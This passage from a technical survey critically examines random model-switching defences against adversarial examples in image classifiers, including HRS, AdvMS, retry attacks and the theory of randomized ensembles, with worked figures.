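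The number of paths is the product of the numbers of channels. Two blocks with 10 channels each give 10 × 10 = 100 paths, and two blocks with 30 channels each give 900. Training every path separately would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained the blocks from the bottom up:

1. Build a complete network with random weights, train it, and keep its lowest block as the first channel.
2. Repeat with new random weights until the lowest block has all its channels, then freeze them.
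3. Put newly initialised upper blocks on top and train them while the switcher sends each input through a random frozen channel. Keep the second block as its first channel.
4. Repeat until the second block is full, then continue with the next block.

In step 3, each new channel learns to work with every channel below it, so all the paths classify clean images well. The number of training runs grows with the sum of the channels instead of their product, so 100 paths take 20 runs and 900 paths take 60.

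### What HRS gained

Wang and colleagues tested HRS on a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, which they split into two blocks. They attacked it with PGD at several strengths and averaged the defence rate (the share of attacks that fail) across those strengths.

| Defence | Paths | Weights stored (ordinary network = 1) | Clean accuracy | Mean defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
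| None | 1 | 1 | 79.17% | 29.18% |
| HRS, 10 × 10 | 100 | 10 | 78.93% | 61.03% |
| HRS, 20 × 20 | 400 | 20 | 78.76% | 66.67% |
| HRS, 30 × 30 | 900 | 30 | 78.69% | 69.70% |

The first hundred paths added almost 32 points. Going from 100 paths to 900 added only 8.67 points, although it took three times the memory and training runs. The gains shrink as they do in adversarial training, at least for this attack.

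The 900 paths are also less varied than 900 separate networks would be. The network is split between its two hidden fully connected layers, so all the convolutional layers are in the lower block. The paths therefore contain only 30 different sets of convolutional layers, each shared by 30 paths.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of blocks while keeping five channels in each, which left the total number of weights unchanged. Under a version of PGD that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, the attack success rate at 8/255 was 85.5% with one block (5 paths), 81.2% with two (25 paths) and 65.9% with three (125 paths). The third block helped most, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 78.74% to 74.92%.

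These defence rates are not robust accuracies, because the attacks were targeted. An attack succeeded only if the network chose the wrong class the attacker wanted, and any other wrong answer counted as a successful defence. The average over several strengths also includes attacks well below the usual budget, which is why even the undefended network scores 29.18%. At 8/255, ordinary PGD succeeded against HRS 51.1% of the time, while it succeeded every time against the other random defences in the comparison, which dropped neurons or added noise.

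### Attacks that account for the random path

Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. The first, EOT, averaged ten gradients per step, each from a random path, and raised the attack success rate only slightly. Averaging more gradients brought no clear further gain. The second, fixed randomness, picks one path and attacks it as if it were the whole defence. Against defences that add noise or drop neurons, this worked about as well as EOT, because all the random versions are small variations on one base network. Against HRS, it did worse than the standard attack, which draws a new path at every step, because no single path represents the others.

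The fixed-randomness result is good evidence that the paths differ. The EOT result is weaker evidence that the defence is robust, because Wang and colleagues list a PGD step size of 0.1, more than three times the budget of 8/255 (0.031). If they ran the attack as described, every step pushed each colour value to one edge of its allowed range, whatever its previous value, so the direction from the latest path replaced those from earlier paths. With small steps, the attack could have built up a perturbation that works against many paths. An attacker with the weights could also average over all 100 paths of the smallest version instead of sampling them.

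MULDEF lost most of its advantage once the attack used every model. HRS might lose less because it has many more combinations, but the published tests do not establish whether it does.

### Robustness per point of accuracy lost

To compare defences that differ in both robustness and clean accuracy, Wang and colleagues introduced the defence efficiency score:

$$\text{DES} = \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t}$$

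The score is Δd/Δt, where Δd is the gain in defence rate over the undefended network and Δt is the loss of clean accuracy. For example, a defence that stops 40 more attacks in every 100 and loses 5 points of clean accuracy scores 8. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the mean score was 35.4 for HRS, 7.4 for adversarial training, 6.2 for Gaussian noise and 0.8 for dropout.

HRS scores so well largely because it loses very little clean accuracy. The score divides by this loss, so it becomes unstable when the loss is close to zero. Wang and colleagues added 0.2 percentage points to every loss to limit this problem, but ordinary variation between measurements could still double the score. For the 30 × 30 version, the loss was 0.48 points, and clean accuracy had a reported deviation of 0.23 points. At 8/255, where the gain was about 49 points, a loss of 0.25 points would give a score of 109 and a loss of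 0.71 points a score of 54.

A defence can score high without being robust. With the same correction, a defence that stopped only 7 more attacks in every 100 and lost no clean accuracy would score 35, about the same as HRS. The score also leaves out memory and training, although the largest HRS model stores 30 times as many weights as the original network and needs 60 training runs. The score falls if a stronger attack lowers the defence rate.

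The comparison with adversarial training was also limited. Wang and colleagues trained the adversarially trained networks with perturbation budgets between 0.5/255 and 4.5/255, not the usual 8/255. At an attack strength of 8/255, one of these networks stopped 56.6% of attacks and lost 7.11 points of clean accuracy. HRS stopped only 48.9% but lost at most 0.48 points. The attack may have been too weak to test HRS properly, so the gap in robustness may be larger than these figures suggest.

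### Attackers who can try again

Robust accuracy averaged over random draws assumes that the attacker gets one attempt per image. Many attackers can submit the same image again. Suppose a pool has four equally likely models and an image fools one of them. Each attempt succeeds with probability 25%, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

An attacker can submit the same image to a random classifier repeatedly until it makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating the attempt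 doesn't help the attacker.

The damage from repeated attempts depends on how the failures are spread across images. If a quarter of the attacked images fool all four models and the rest fool none, the average success rate is still 25%, but further attempts don't raise it. Switching helps most against a single attempt when each perturbation fools only a few models, but retries also help the attacker most in that case. With unlimited attempts, the defence holds only on images that fool none of the models.

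Lucas and colleagues showed this effect in randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that uses the same noise every time. As the attacker made more attempts, the random version became less robust than the fixed one, even with the usual 100 noisy copies per vote.

They also tested whether randomness adds any robustness on a single attempt by fixing the noise in three defences to make them deterministic. Robustness stayed nearly the same for two of them: randomised smoothing with at least about five copies, and a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with an energy-based model. They concluded that the robustness came from the voting and the clean-up, not from the randomness.

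The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) to remove both the noise and the attacker's perturbation. Accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns. Rotating three patterns matched the accuracy of random noise. Variation thus accounted for 21 points under this attack, but the evidence is less clear than for the other two defences because the changing noise may simply have made the attack's gradients less useful. Lucas and colleagues' argument about retries applies directly to model switching, but they did not measure its effect.

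A defender could make resubmitting the same image useless by deriving the choice of model from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always goes to the same model. The attacker could then slightly change an unimportant pixel to trigger a new choice. Limiting failed attempts would help more, where the application allows it. Retries matter most where attempts take little effort and one success is enough, for example when someone tries to upload a forbidden image.

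### Attackers who learn only from queries

Randomness is more useful against attackers who don't have the weights. Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness only for white-box defences, and accept that randomness can hinder query-based black-box attacks. In these attacks, the attacker changes an image slightly, compares the model's new output with the old one, and keeps changes that help. If a different model answers the second query, the difference in output may come from the switch rather than the change to the image.

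In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed a simpler defence that adds random noise to every query. They found that the defence is stronger, even against attackers who adapt to it, when the noise is larger relative to the changes the attacker makes when probing the model. By analogy, switching should hinder query-based attackers most when the models' outputs differ by more than the small effects the attacker is trying to measure.

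Attackers can respond by repeating queries. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who submitted each test input several times and discarded any that received inconsistent answers. This raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%. However, the randomness still means the attacker needs more queries.

Switching helps less against a black-box attacker who trains a substitute model and relies on transfer. In MULDEF's test of this attack on CIFAR-10, switching raised accuracy under FGSM from 70.32% to 72.82%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 70.71% to 65.28%. The attacker crafts the image on the substitute, so switching can interfere only while the attacker is collecting labels to train that substitute.

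### Moving target defence in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on "moving target defence" often doesn't draw one model at random for each query. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses a pool of networks to detect falsified measurements, but combines their decisions, as a deterministic ensemble does. *SAGE* (2025), a defence for systems that detect network intrusions, learns which defence to use for each input instead of choosing at random. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) varies the electrical properties of power lines instead of switching models. For language models, the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) lists random selection among several models as a defence against harmful prompts and notes the computation it requires.

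Random switching needs models with different weak points, but recent evidence on how attacks transfer between models shows that new random weights, and even new architectures, give only partial protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested whether retraining a detector from a different random start would protect it. Attacks made on one version still worked on the other, though less often. When the attacker trained several versions and attacked them together, the success rate came close to that of a direct attack. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight models that read marks on ballots, including very different architectures, and found that none was immune to examples made against the others.

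Switching may offer even less protection when the models are adversarially trained. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers and found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinary ones. AdvMS switches between adversarially trained models, so each is harder to fool, but a perturbation that fools one may be more likely to fool the others.

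## AdvMS: adversarially trained models, one picked at random

Each channel added to HRS brought less protection than the one before, and intensifying adversarial training also yields diminishing gains. Largely the same group then combined the two approaches in *AdvMS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), short for Adversarially Trained Model Switching, which proposed adversarially training several models and picking one at random to answer each query. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Topics of deep learning in security and compression* (Wang, 2021), gives a fuller account and presents AdvMS as an answer to the shrinking gains of HRS.

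### Sources and costs

In the AdvMS paper, a defence's source is whatever produces its robustness, and its cost is whatever the defender gives up for it. In adversarial training, the source is the trained weights and the cost is clean accuracy. In random switching, the source is the random choice and the cost is memory, because the defender has to store every model. Switching barely reduces clean accuracy, since the models all classify clean images about equally well.

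According to the group, if a defence has only one source of robustness and one drawback, its robustness levels off as the defender strengthens it, and the drawback can become unacceptable. For example, a designer who can accept losing 3 points of clean accuracy but not 15 has to stop strengthening adversarial training early, even if the device has plenty of unused memory.

Wang therefore gives two principles for combining defences:

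- The components should have different sources, so that they don't interfere with each other.
- The components should have different costs, so that the defender can spread the burden instead of buying ever smaller gains with one resource.

The first principle assumes that different sources work independently, which is doubtful here. Switching helps only if the models have different weak points, and these weak points depend on the weights that adversarial training produces. If adversarial examples transfer better from adversarially trained models, as Awad and colleagues found, strengthening the adversarial training could make switching less effective.

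The second principle does not account for training computation, which both components increase. AdvMS adversarially trains each of its M models, so five models take five times as much training computation as one.

### How the pool works

A defender sets up AdvMS in three steps:

1. Create M networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and adversarially train each one separately, with the same data, settings and training budget.
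2. Store all M trained networks.
3. For each query, draw one network at random and return its answer.

The defender can adjust the training budget and the number of models, M. With M = 1, AdvMS is ordinary adversarial training, and with a training budget of zero it is ordinary random switching. This makes it easy to measure what each component adds.

AdvMS switches between whole networks, whereas HRS switches between blocks. In the memory HRS uses for 100 paths through two blocks, AdvMS can store only ten models, but those models share no layers. For block switching, Wang and colleagues had suggested storing the channels in different places and updating them periodically, to reduce the risk of leaking information about the model. A defender could do the same with AdvMS, but each new model would need its own adversarial training.

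Wang argues that a random choice should make attacks harder because the models have different weak points and the gradient changes with every draw. Wang acknowledges that attackers can largely overcome the changing gradients by averaging them, although this takes more queries and computation.

The lasting benefit must therefore come from the networks having different weak points. As evidence, Wang attacked several networks that differed only in their starting weights and plotted the adversarial examples along two randomly selected input dimensions at a time. The examples lay in different directions from the original image. But the networks may still share a weak point, because separate attacks on two networks can end at different places even when a third perturbation would fool both. An attacker targeting the whole pool would search for that shared perturbation.

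### Testing AdvMS against its components

The group tested AdvMS with small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared it with adversarial training alone and switching alone, under FGSM, PGD and CW-PGD at several strengths. CW-PGD takes the same small steps as PGD but uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, which the attacker tries to lower:

$$f(x+\delta) = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right)$$

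Here Zᵢ is the network's output score for class i, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and κ is the lead the attacker wants for that class. Suppose an image scores 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", and the attacker wants "ship" to lead by 2. The loss starts at 7 − 1 = 6, reaches zero when the score for "ship" equals the highest other score, and stops falling at −2, when "ship" leads by 2.

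The group ran each attack in two settings. In the setting they call white-box, the attacker follows the gradient of whichever model the defence draws at each step. In the EOT setting, the attacker averages ten such gradients per step, as in the HRS experiments.

Sampling makes sense for the hundreds of paths in HRS, but not for a handful of models. An attacker who draws ten times from four equally likely models has a 22% chance of missing at least one of them. Using each model once would give the exact average with four gradients instead of ten. The sampling errors partly cancel over many steps, so they may not have changed the results much, but the exact attack would have been stronger.

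AdvMS had a lower attack success rate than either component alone in every setting. The advantage was clearest under PGD and CW-PGD, where the separate components offered less protection. However, AdvMS uses more memory than a single adversarially trained model and more training computation than a pool of the same size without adversarial training.

The success rates can't be converted into robust accuracies, because Wang mainly used targeted attacks, as in the HRS tests. Suppose a pool labels 50 of 100 attacked images correctly, assigns 25 to the attacker's chosen class and assigns 25 to other wrong classes. The attack success rate is 25%, but the robust accuracy is 50%.

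### Why the curves flatten

The group varied the number of models and the training budget separately to see what each contributes. With pools of two, three and four models, a larger training budget always made CIFAR-10 attacks less successful. The first increase, from no adversarial training to a budget of 2/255, helped a great deal, but each later increase helped less than the one before.

Varying the number of models gave a similar result. At training budgets of 2, 4 and 6/255, going from one model to two clearly improved robustness, and adding more brought smaller gains.

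Simple arithmetic explains much of the second pattern. Suppose an attacker targets one model in the pool and fools it on a share s of images, while the same perturbations fool each of the other models on a smaller share t. With M equally likely models, the average success rate is

$$\frac{s + (M-1)\,t}{M} \;=\; t + \frac{s-t}{M}$$

The second model removes half the difference between s and t, the third a sixth, the fourth a twelfth and the fifth a twentieth. The success rate never falls below t, however many models the defender adds.

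In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, seven-step PGD left their network with 50.0% accuracy and a second adversarially trained copy with 64.2%. Realistic values are therefore 50.0% for s and 35.8% for t. The table shows the formula's results with these values for pools of different sizes.

| Models in the pool | Images misclassified | Improvement from the last model added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – |
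| 2 | 42.9% | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 40.5% | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 39.4% | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 38.6% | 0.7 points |
| Unlimited | 35.8% | – |

With five models, switching provides four-fifths of its maximum gain against this attack. An attacker who targets the whole pool can succeed more often than the table shows, so the defender gains even less.

Wang also plotted attack success against clean accuracy for PGD at 8/255, with a separate curve for each pool size. Larger pools moved the curve towards lower attack success and higher clean accuracy, both with and without EOT. But the curves flattened at the largest training budgets, where clean accuracy is lowest. There, the defender gives up more accuracy for little extra protection, as with a single model.

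### A higher curve or a longer rise?

Wang and colleagues claim in the paper that using several sources "mitigates" the plateau. In the thesis, Wang goes further and describes multi-source defences as a way to break the limitation of single-source ones.

Combining the two defences is reasonable because the gains from each level off. If larger training budgets have stopped helping much, adding a second model may help more than raising the budget again. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming that every step takes the same resources and that the gains add up. At each step, the defender chooses whichever option adds more robustness.

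| Step | Adversarial training alone | Adversarial training and switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +16 points | +16 points (larger training budget) |
| 2 | +8 | +8 (larger training budget) |
| 3 | +4 | +6 (second model) |
| 4 | +2 | +4 (larger training budget) |
| 5 | +1 | +2 (larger training budget) |
| 6 | +0.5 | +2 (third model) |
| Total | 31.5 points | 38 points |

In this example, the combined defence improves for longer, which delays the plateau but does not remove it, because the gains from both options keep shrinking. Once switching adds little more, the combined curve stays a roughly fixed distance above the other curve.

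The published curves don't establish even this delay. To escape the budget plateau, a pool's robustness would have to keep rising at training budgets where a single network's has levelled off. Wang found that the gains shrank at all three pool sizes, and did not claim that they shrank later in larger pools. The plots do show that a larger pool is harder to fool at the same clean accuracy, so it does better on the plateau, but it needs more memory and training.

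The result is also hard to judge because the defence both lowers clean accuracy and uses more memory. A plot of attack success against clean accuracy doesn't show the memory that each added model needs. Training computation would allow both kinds of defence to be compared on one scale. By Bartoldson and colleagues' rule for dividing computation, the amount needed for five models could instead train a single network about 2.2 times as large on about 2.3 times as many images. For the same memory as the five models, the alternative is one network with five times as many weights, although it would take more computation per query. AdvMS was not compared with either network, so a single larger network might have matched the pool.

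The group's claim about flexibility has better support. A defender with spare memory can use more models and a smaller training budget, while one with little memory can do the opposite. This choice is useful even if increasing either setting has diminishing returns.

### What a stronger attack could change

All of these gains depend on the attacks used to measure them. The group did not use an attack like ARC, which targets each model in turn, so the tests could have missed perturbations that averaging hides.

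A basic version of this test would have taken little compute. The attacker could run ordinary PGD against each of four models, try each of the four resulting images on the whole pool, and keep the one that fools the most models. This takes four gradients per step in total, compared with ten for the ten-sample EOT attack. If it had succeeded more often than EOT, the reported success rates would have been too low.

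The results are also hard to compare with other work because the group presented most of them as plots. Readers can see which defence does better, but can't reliably tell a gain of two points from a gain of three. Differences that small matter most on the flat parts of the curves, which are the evidence for or against a plateau. The success rates also don't account for attackers who can resubmit an image.

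### The same recipe as a baseline

Jasser and Garibay (2021), in *Resilience from Diversity*, mention AdvMS in one sentence, as an earlier switching approach applied to adversarially trained models. They don't discuss sources, costs or the plateau, but they used the same method as a baseline with ten ResNet-18 networks, which gives some idea of how it performs with larger models.

The paper's own method tries to make the models differ. During training, it regularly compares the current model's first-layer weights with those of another model in the pool. If certain weights are too similar, it pushes them apart by adding or subtracting a small amount. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with attacks at 8/255. The adversarially trained pools used 20-step PGD, also at 8/255.

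| Attack | Ordinary pool | Ordinary pool, weights pushed apart | Adversarially trained pool | Adversarially trained pool, weights pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.34% | 95.24% | 84.37% | 83.57% |
| PGD | 12.36% | 35.84% | 58.85% | 59.16% |
| PGD with EOT | 12.50% | 35.16% | 59.30% | 59.45% |
| AutoAttack | 12.23% | 39.76% | 61.70% | 61.61% |

The attacker made each adversarial example on one randomly chosen model, and all ten models then classified it. The ordinary pool kept only about 12% accuracy. Nine of the ten models were not the target, so most of the perturbations must have transferred. With these networks, switching alone offered almost no protection at the usual budget.

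The adversarially trained pool did far better, but its clean accuracy was 11 points lower. The results don't show how much switching contributed, because the comparison has no single adversarially trained network. Jasser and Garibay found that using more than ten models didn't affect robustness, which fits the AdvMS group's finding that robustness levelled off with smaller pools.

The figures for the adversarially trained pool are probably too high. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, yet the pool kept more accuracy under AutoAttack. This can happen when an attack fools the model it targets but its perturbations transfer poorly to the other models. EOT didn't lower accuracy either, but it wouldn't help if the attacker averaged repeated gradients of one fixed model. A perturbation optimised against all ten models would be a much harder test.

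The two middle columns and the last one are also relevant to AdvMS's assumption that different sources don't interfere. Pushing the models' weights apart lost most of its benefit once adversarial training had made each model robust. It raised accuracy under PGD by 23.5 points for the ordinary pool, but by only 0.3 for the adversarially trained pool. With attacks at 16/255, the adversarially trained pool still gained only 1.6 points, from 30.97% to 32.58%. Attacks aimed at a single model should favour a pool whose members differ, so an overly strong test is unlikely to explain the small gain.

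## When random choice between models lowers risk

Random switching can make a pool more robust than its members only on inputs where the attacker has no single perturbation that fools every vulnerable member. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) turns this idea into an exact formula for two models and upper and lower bounds for larger pools. The results hold for any classifiers and any number of classes, so they apply to the adversarially trained networks in AdvMS.

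### The order of play

The theory treats attack and defence as a game with three moves:

1. The defender fixes the models and the probability of drawing each one.
2. The attacker, who knows the models and the probabilities, chooses one perturbation for each input.
3. The defence draws a model, and that model labels the perturbed input.

In MTDeep's game, the attacker picked one of three ready-made attacks and used it on every image. Here the attacker is much stronger because it can use any perturbation within the budget, and a different one for each image.

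The adversarial risk of the pool is

$$\eta(p) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i p_i\, \mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) \neq y\}\right]$$

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing model fᵢ, and the term after it is 1 if that model gets the perturbed input wrong and 0 otherwise. The attacker therefore looks for the perturbation that fools the models with the largest total probability. If one perturbation fools two models with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, and another fools a single model with probability 0.4, the attacker uses the first and succeeds half the time.

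### Two models

With two models, every input falls into one of five situations. In the invented example below, the last three columns show how much each situation adds to the risk of model 1, of model 2, and of a pool that randomly picks each model half the time.

| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equal drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but not both at once | 8% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
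| Fool both with one perturbation | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Fool only model 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Fool only model 2 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Fool neither | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 58% | 58% | 54% |

The pool's risk is four points lower than either model's, and the whole gain comes from the inputs in the first row, which Dbouk and Shanbhag call R₁. On these inputs, the attacker has to guess which model will answer and guesses wrong half the time. On inputs where only one model is vulnerable, the pool does only as well as the average of the two.

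The general formula follows from the same table. Averaging the two models' risks gives the right contribution for every row except R₁, where the average counts every input in full but the pool fails only half the time. Subtracting half of P(R₁), the share of inputs in that group, corrects this:

$$\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P(R_1)\right)$$

In the example, this is (58 + 58 − 8) / 2 = 54%.

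Suppose model 1 is the more robust of the two. By the formula, equal drawing has a lower risk than model 1 alone exactly when P(R₁) is larger than η₂ − η₁. If the risks are 50% and 60%, R₁ has to contain more than 10% of inputs. If it contains 20%, equal drawing gives a risk of 45%. If it contains 8%, the risk is 51%, and the defender should always use model 1.

Drawing the two models with uneven probabilities never gives a lower risk than the best of equal drawing and either model alone. On R₁ the attacker targets whichever model the defence uses more, so the success rate there is lowest at 50/50. On all other inputs, moving probability from one model to the other changes the risk at a constant rate. The total risk therefore changes linearly on each side of 50/50, so it is lowest either at 50/50 or when the defence uses only one model. If the models have risks of 50% and 60% and R₁ contains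 20% of inputs, using model 1 60% of the time gives a risk of 46%, compared with 45% for equal drawing and 50% for model 1 alone. MTDeep's best mix was uneven because its attacker could not choose a different attack for each image.

This result favours the way AdvMS builds its pool. The networks differ only in their starting weights, so their risks should be similar, in which case even a small R₁ is enough for a gain. The condition is much harder to meet for boosted adversarial training, which pairs a robust network with one that an attacker can almost always fool.

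### How transfer removes the gain

When perturbations transfer better between the models, inputs move from R₁ to the group where one perturbation fools both models. Each model's own risk stays the same, but the pool's risk rises.

| In R₁ | One perturbation fools both | Each model's risk | Pool's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 45% | 58% | 54% |
| 4% | 49% | 58% | 56% |
| 0% | 53% | 58% | 58% |

Stronger adversarial training can lower each model's risk, which lowers the pool's risk, but it can also make the models' weak points more alike, which shrinks P(R₁) and raises the pool's risk. Suppose each model's risk falls from 58% to 55% while P(R₁) falls from 8% to 2%. The pool's risk is then (55 + 55 − 2) / 2, or 54%, the same as before. AdvMS's principle that its two sources of robustness should not interfere requires P(R₁) to stay roughly constant as the training budget grows, but the AdvMS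 experiments did not measure P(R₁).

Ordinary transfer tests can't measure it either. If a perturbation made on model 1 fails on model 2, model 2 may be safe on that input, in which case the input isn't in R₁. Or a different perturbation might have fooled both models.

Transfer tests give an upper limit on the size of R₁. The transfer rates that Mądry and colleagues measured imply a risk of at least 42.9% for a pool of two. If each model's true risk is 50%, then by the formula R₁ contains at most 14.2% of images. The real share could be anywhere from zero to that limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect P(R₁) to be small in practice compared with the models' own risks, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

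### Why equally robust models cannot hurt each other

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the two-model formula to pools of any size:

$$\eta(p) = \sum_i p_i\,\eta_i - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\pi(x,y)\right]$$

The first part is the average risk of the members. The second is the average matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses to an opponent who notices, while one who tosses the coin has an even chance of winning.

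The gap π for one input is the total probability of all the models the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of models that a single perturbation can fool. If the attacker could fool each of five equally likely models separately, but at most three with any single perturbation, the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For the two models above, the gap is 0.5 on the 8% of inputs in R₁ and zero elsewhere, which gives the same four-point gain.

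The gap can't be negative, because an attacker facing the pool must use one perturbation against all the models instead of the best one against each. A pool's risk is therefore never higher than the average of its members' risks. If every model has a risk of 58%, the pool's risk is at most 58%, however well perturbations transfer.

A deterministic ensemble that averages its members' output scores has no such guarantee. Suppose the attacker can fool model 1 on 10% of inputs and model 2 on a separate 10%, and the fooled model is always the more confident of the two. Averaging the scores then gives a risk of 20%, while picking a model at random keeps the risk at 10%, the same as for each model alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that lacking this guarantee doesn't make deterministic ensembles more vulnerable in general.

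The guarantee for random drawing covers one attempt per input, not the repeated attempts that Lucas and colleagues studied.

Choosing at random from a pool of models can eliminate risk entirely. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a single input and infinitely many linear classifiers, where the attacker can fool each classifier only by moving the input to the edge of the budget in a direction specific to that classifier. Each classifier alone has a risk of 100%. If the defender picks one at random, any given perturbation has practically no chance of fooling it, and the risk falls to zero. But random choice gains nothing when the classifiers have parallel decision boundaries, because a perturbation that crosses the furthest boundary within reach also crosses all the nearer ones.

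### Limits for larger pools

For M models whose risks run from η₁, the lowest, to η_M, the highest, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that

$$\min_{k}\; \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta(p) \;\le\; \eta_M$$

whatever the drawing probabilities. With risks of 50%, 60% and 90%, the three ratios are 50%, 30% and 30%, so no random mix of these models can have a risk below 30%.

Suppose an attacker can fool each of M equally robust models on a share η of inputs. Any random mix uses at least one model with probability 1/M or more, so an attacker who always targets that model succeeds at least η/M of the time, which sets a lower limit on the risk. When the models' risks differ, the best possible pool is one in which every perturbation fools only one model, and every input that is unsafe for a robust model is also unsafe for the weaker ones. The defender then draws with equal probability from the k most robust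 models, choosing k to minimise the risk of the weakest of them divided by k.

A weak model may be useless even if it fails in a completely different way from the others. If the second model's risk is more than twice the first's, no mix of the two can have a lower risk than the first model alone. For later additions, Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest as a rule of thumb that the risk of model m + 1 should be at most 1 + 1/m times that of model m. For example, the fifth model's risk should be at most 1.25 times the fourth's.

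Each added model lowers risk by less than the one before, even in an ideal pool where no perturbation fools two models. If each model has a risk of 58%, the lowest possible risk is 29% with two models, 19.3% with three, 14.5% with four and 11.6% with five. In real pools, some inputs have a perturbation that fools every model, and changing the probability of choosing each model can't help with those. These inputs set a minimum risk, which is 45% in the two-model example. A third model would lower that minimum only if it resisted some of the perturbations that fool the first two.

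AdvMS draws all its models equally often, which isn't always best. For three models, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the defender only has to compare four kinds of mix: one model alone, two models equally, all three equally, or one model half the time and the others a quarter each. The last mix suits a pool in which two models tend to fail together. Suppose that on 80% of inputs, the attacker can fool either model 1 alone or models 2 and 3 together. On the other 20%, model 1 is safe and the attacker can fool either model 2 or model 3, but not both. Drawing all three equally often gives a risk of 60%, while using model 1 half the time and the others a quarter each lowers it to 45%.

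Larger pools have too many candidate mixes to check them all, so Dbouk and Shanbhag adjust the probabilities step by step. They attack the current pool on the training images, count how often the perturbations fool each model, and shift probability away from the models that fail most often. The method provably approaches the best mix if the attack always finds the worst perturbation, but real attacks may not always find it.

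### Theorems that seem to disagree

These formulas compare a pool with its own members. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a random mix can beat every deterministic classifier, including ones outside the pool. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, also argued for random defences. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues then proved that, with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mix. All three papers are correct, but they rest on different assumptions.

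| Work | Classes | Classifiers the defender may use | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Two | Any based on the sign of a continuous score | Pays for changing inputs | Some random mix beats any given deterministic classifier |
| Meunier and colleagues | Any number | Any set of models, drawn at random | Pays nothing and may also randomise | The defender loses nothing by having to move first |
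| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues | Two | Any pool, plus votes among its members | Pays nothing | Some vote does at least as well as the random mix |

### An attacker who pays for each change

In Pinot and colleagues' game, the attacker's score is the share of inputs the defence gets wrong, minus a penalty λ for each input the attacker changes. They also treat a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Their theorem pairs any deterministic classifier with the classifier that responds best to the optimal attack on it. Choosing randomly between the two always gives the attacker a lower score than using the original alone, provided that the original is chosen with a probability below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

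Suppose the attacker's penalty for moving an input is 0.3, and the defence uses the original classifier 80% of the time and a new one otherwise. The optimal attack on the original moves every input near the decision boundary across it and leaves the rest unchanged. To counter this, the new classifier reverses the original's labels in the strip along the boundary. The attacker gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 from each input in that strip when the original is used alone. Against the mix, moving the input across the boundary fools only the original classifier, so the gain falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

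The new classifier also adds weak points, because the attacker can move inputs into the strip from just outside it. But this fools only the new classifier, so the attacker would gain 0.2 and incur a penalty of 0.3, and therefore leaves those inputs alone.

Standard robustness tests don't penalise the attacker for altering inputs, so the mix lowers the attacker's expected gain from 1 to 0.8 for each input in the strip but raises it from 0 to 0.2 for each input just outside. The mix then helps only if more inputs lie inside the strip than in the next one out, but a good classifier puts its boundary where inputs are sparse. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy. Pinot and colleagues based boosted adversarial training on the theorem, but the evidence for that method didn't hold up. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that, under the ARC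 attack, such pools were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

### What a mixed equilibrium does and does not give

Meunier and colleagues remove the penalty and let both the attacker and the defender randomise. In their example, inputs lie at three points on a line. Half are cats at 0, a quarter are dogs at −1, and a quarter are dogs at +1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. Model 1 answers "dog" below −0.5, and model 2 answers "dog" above 0.5.

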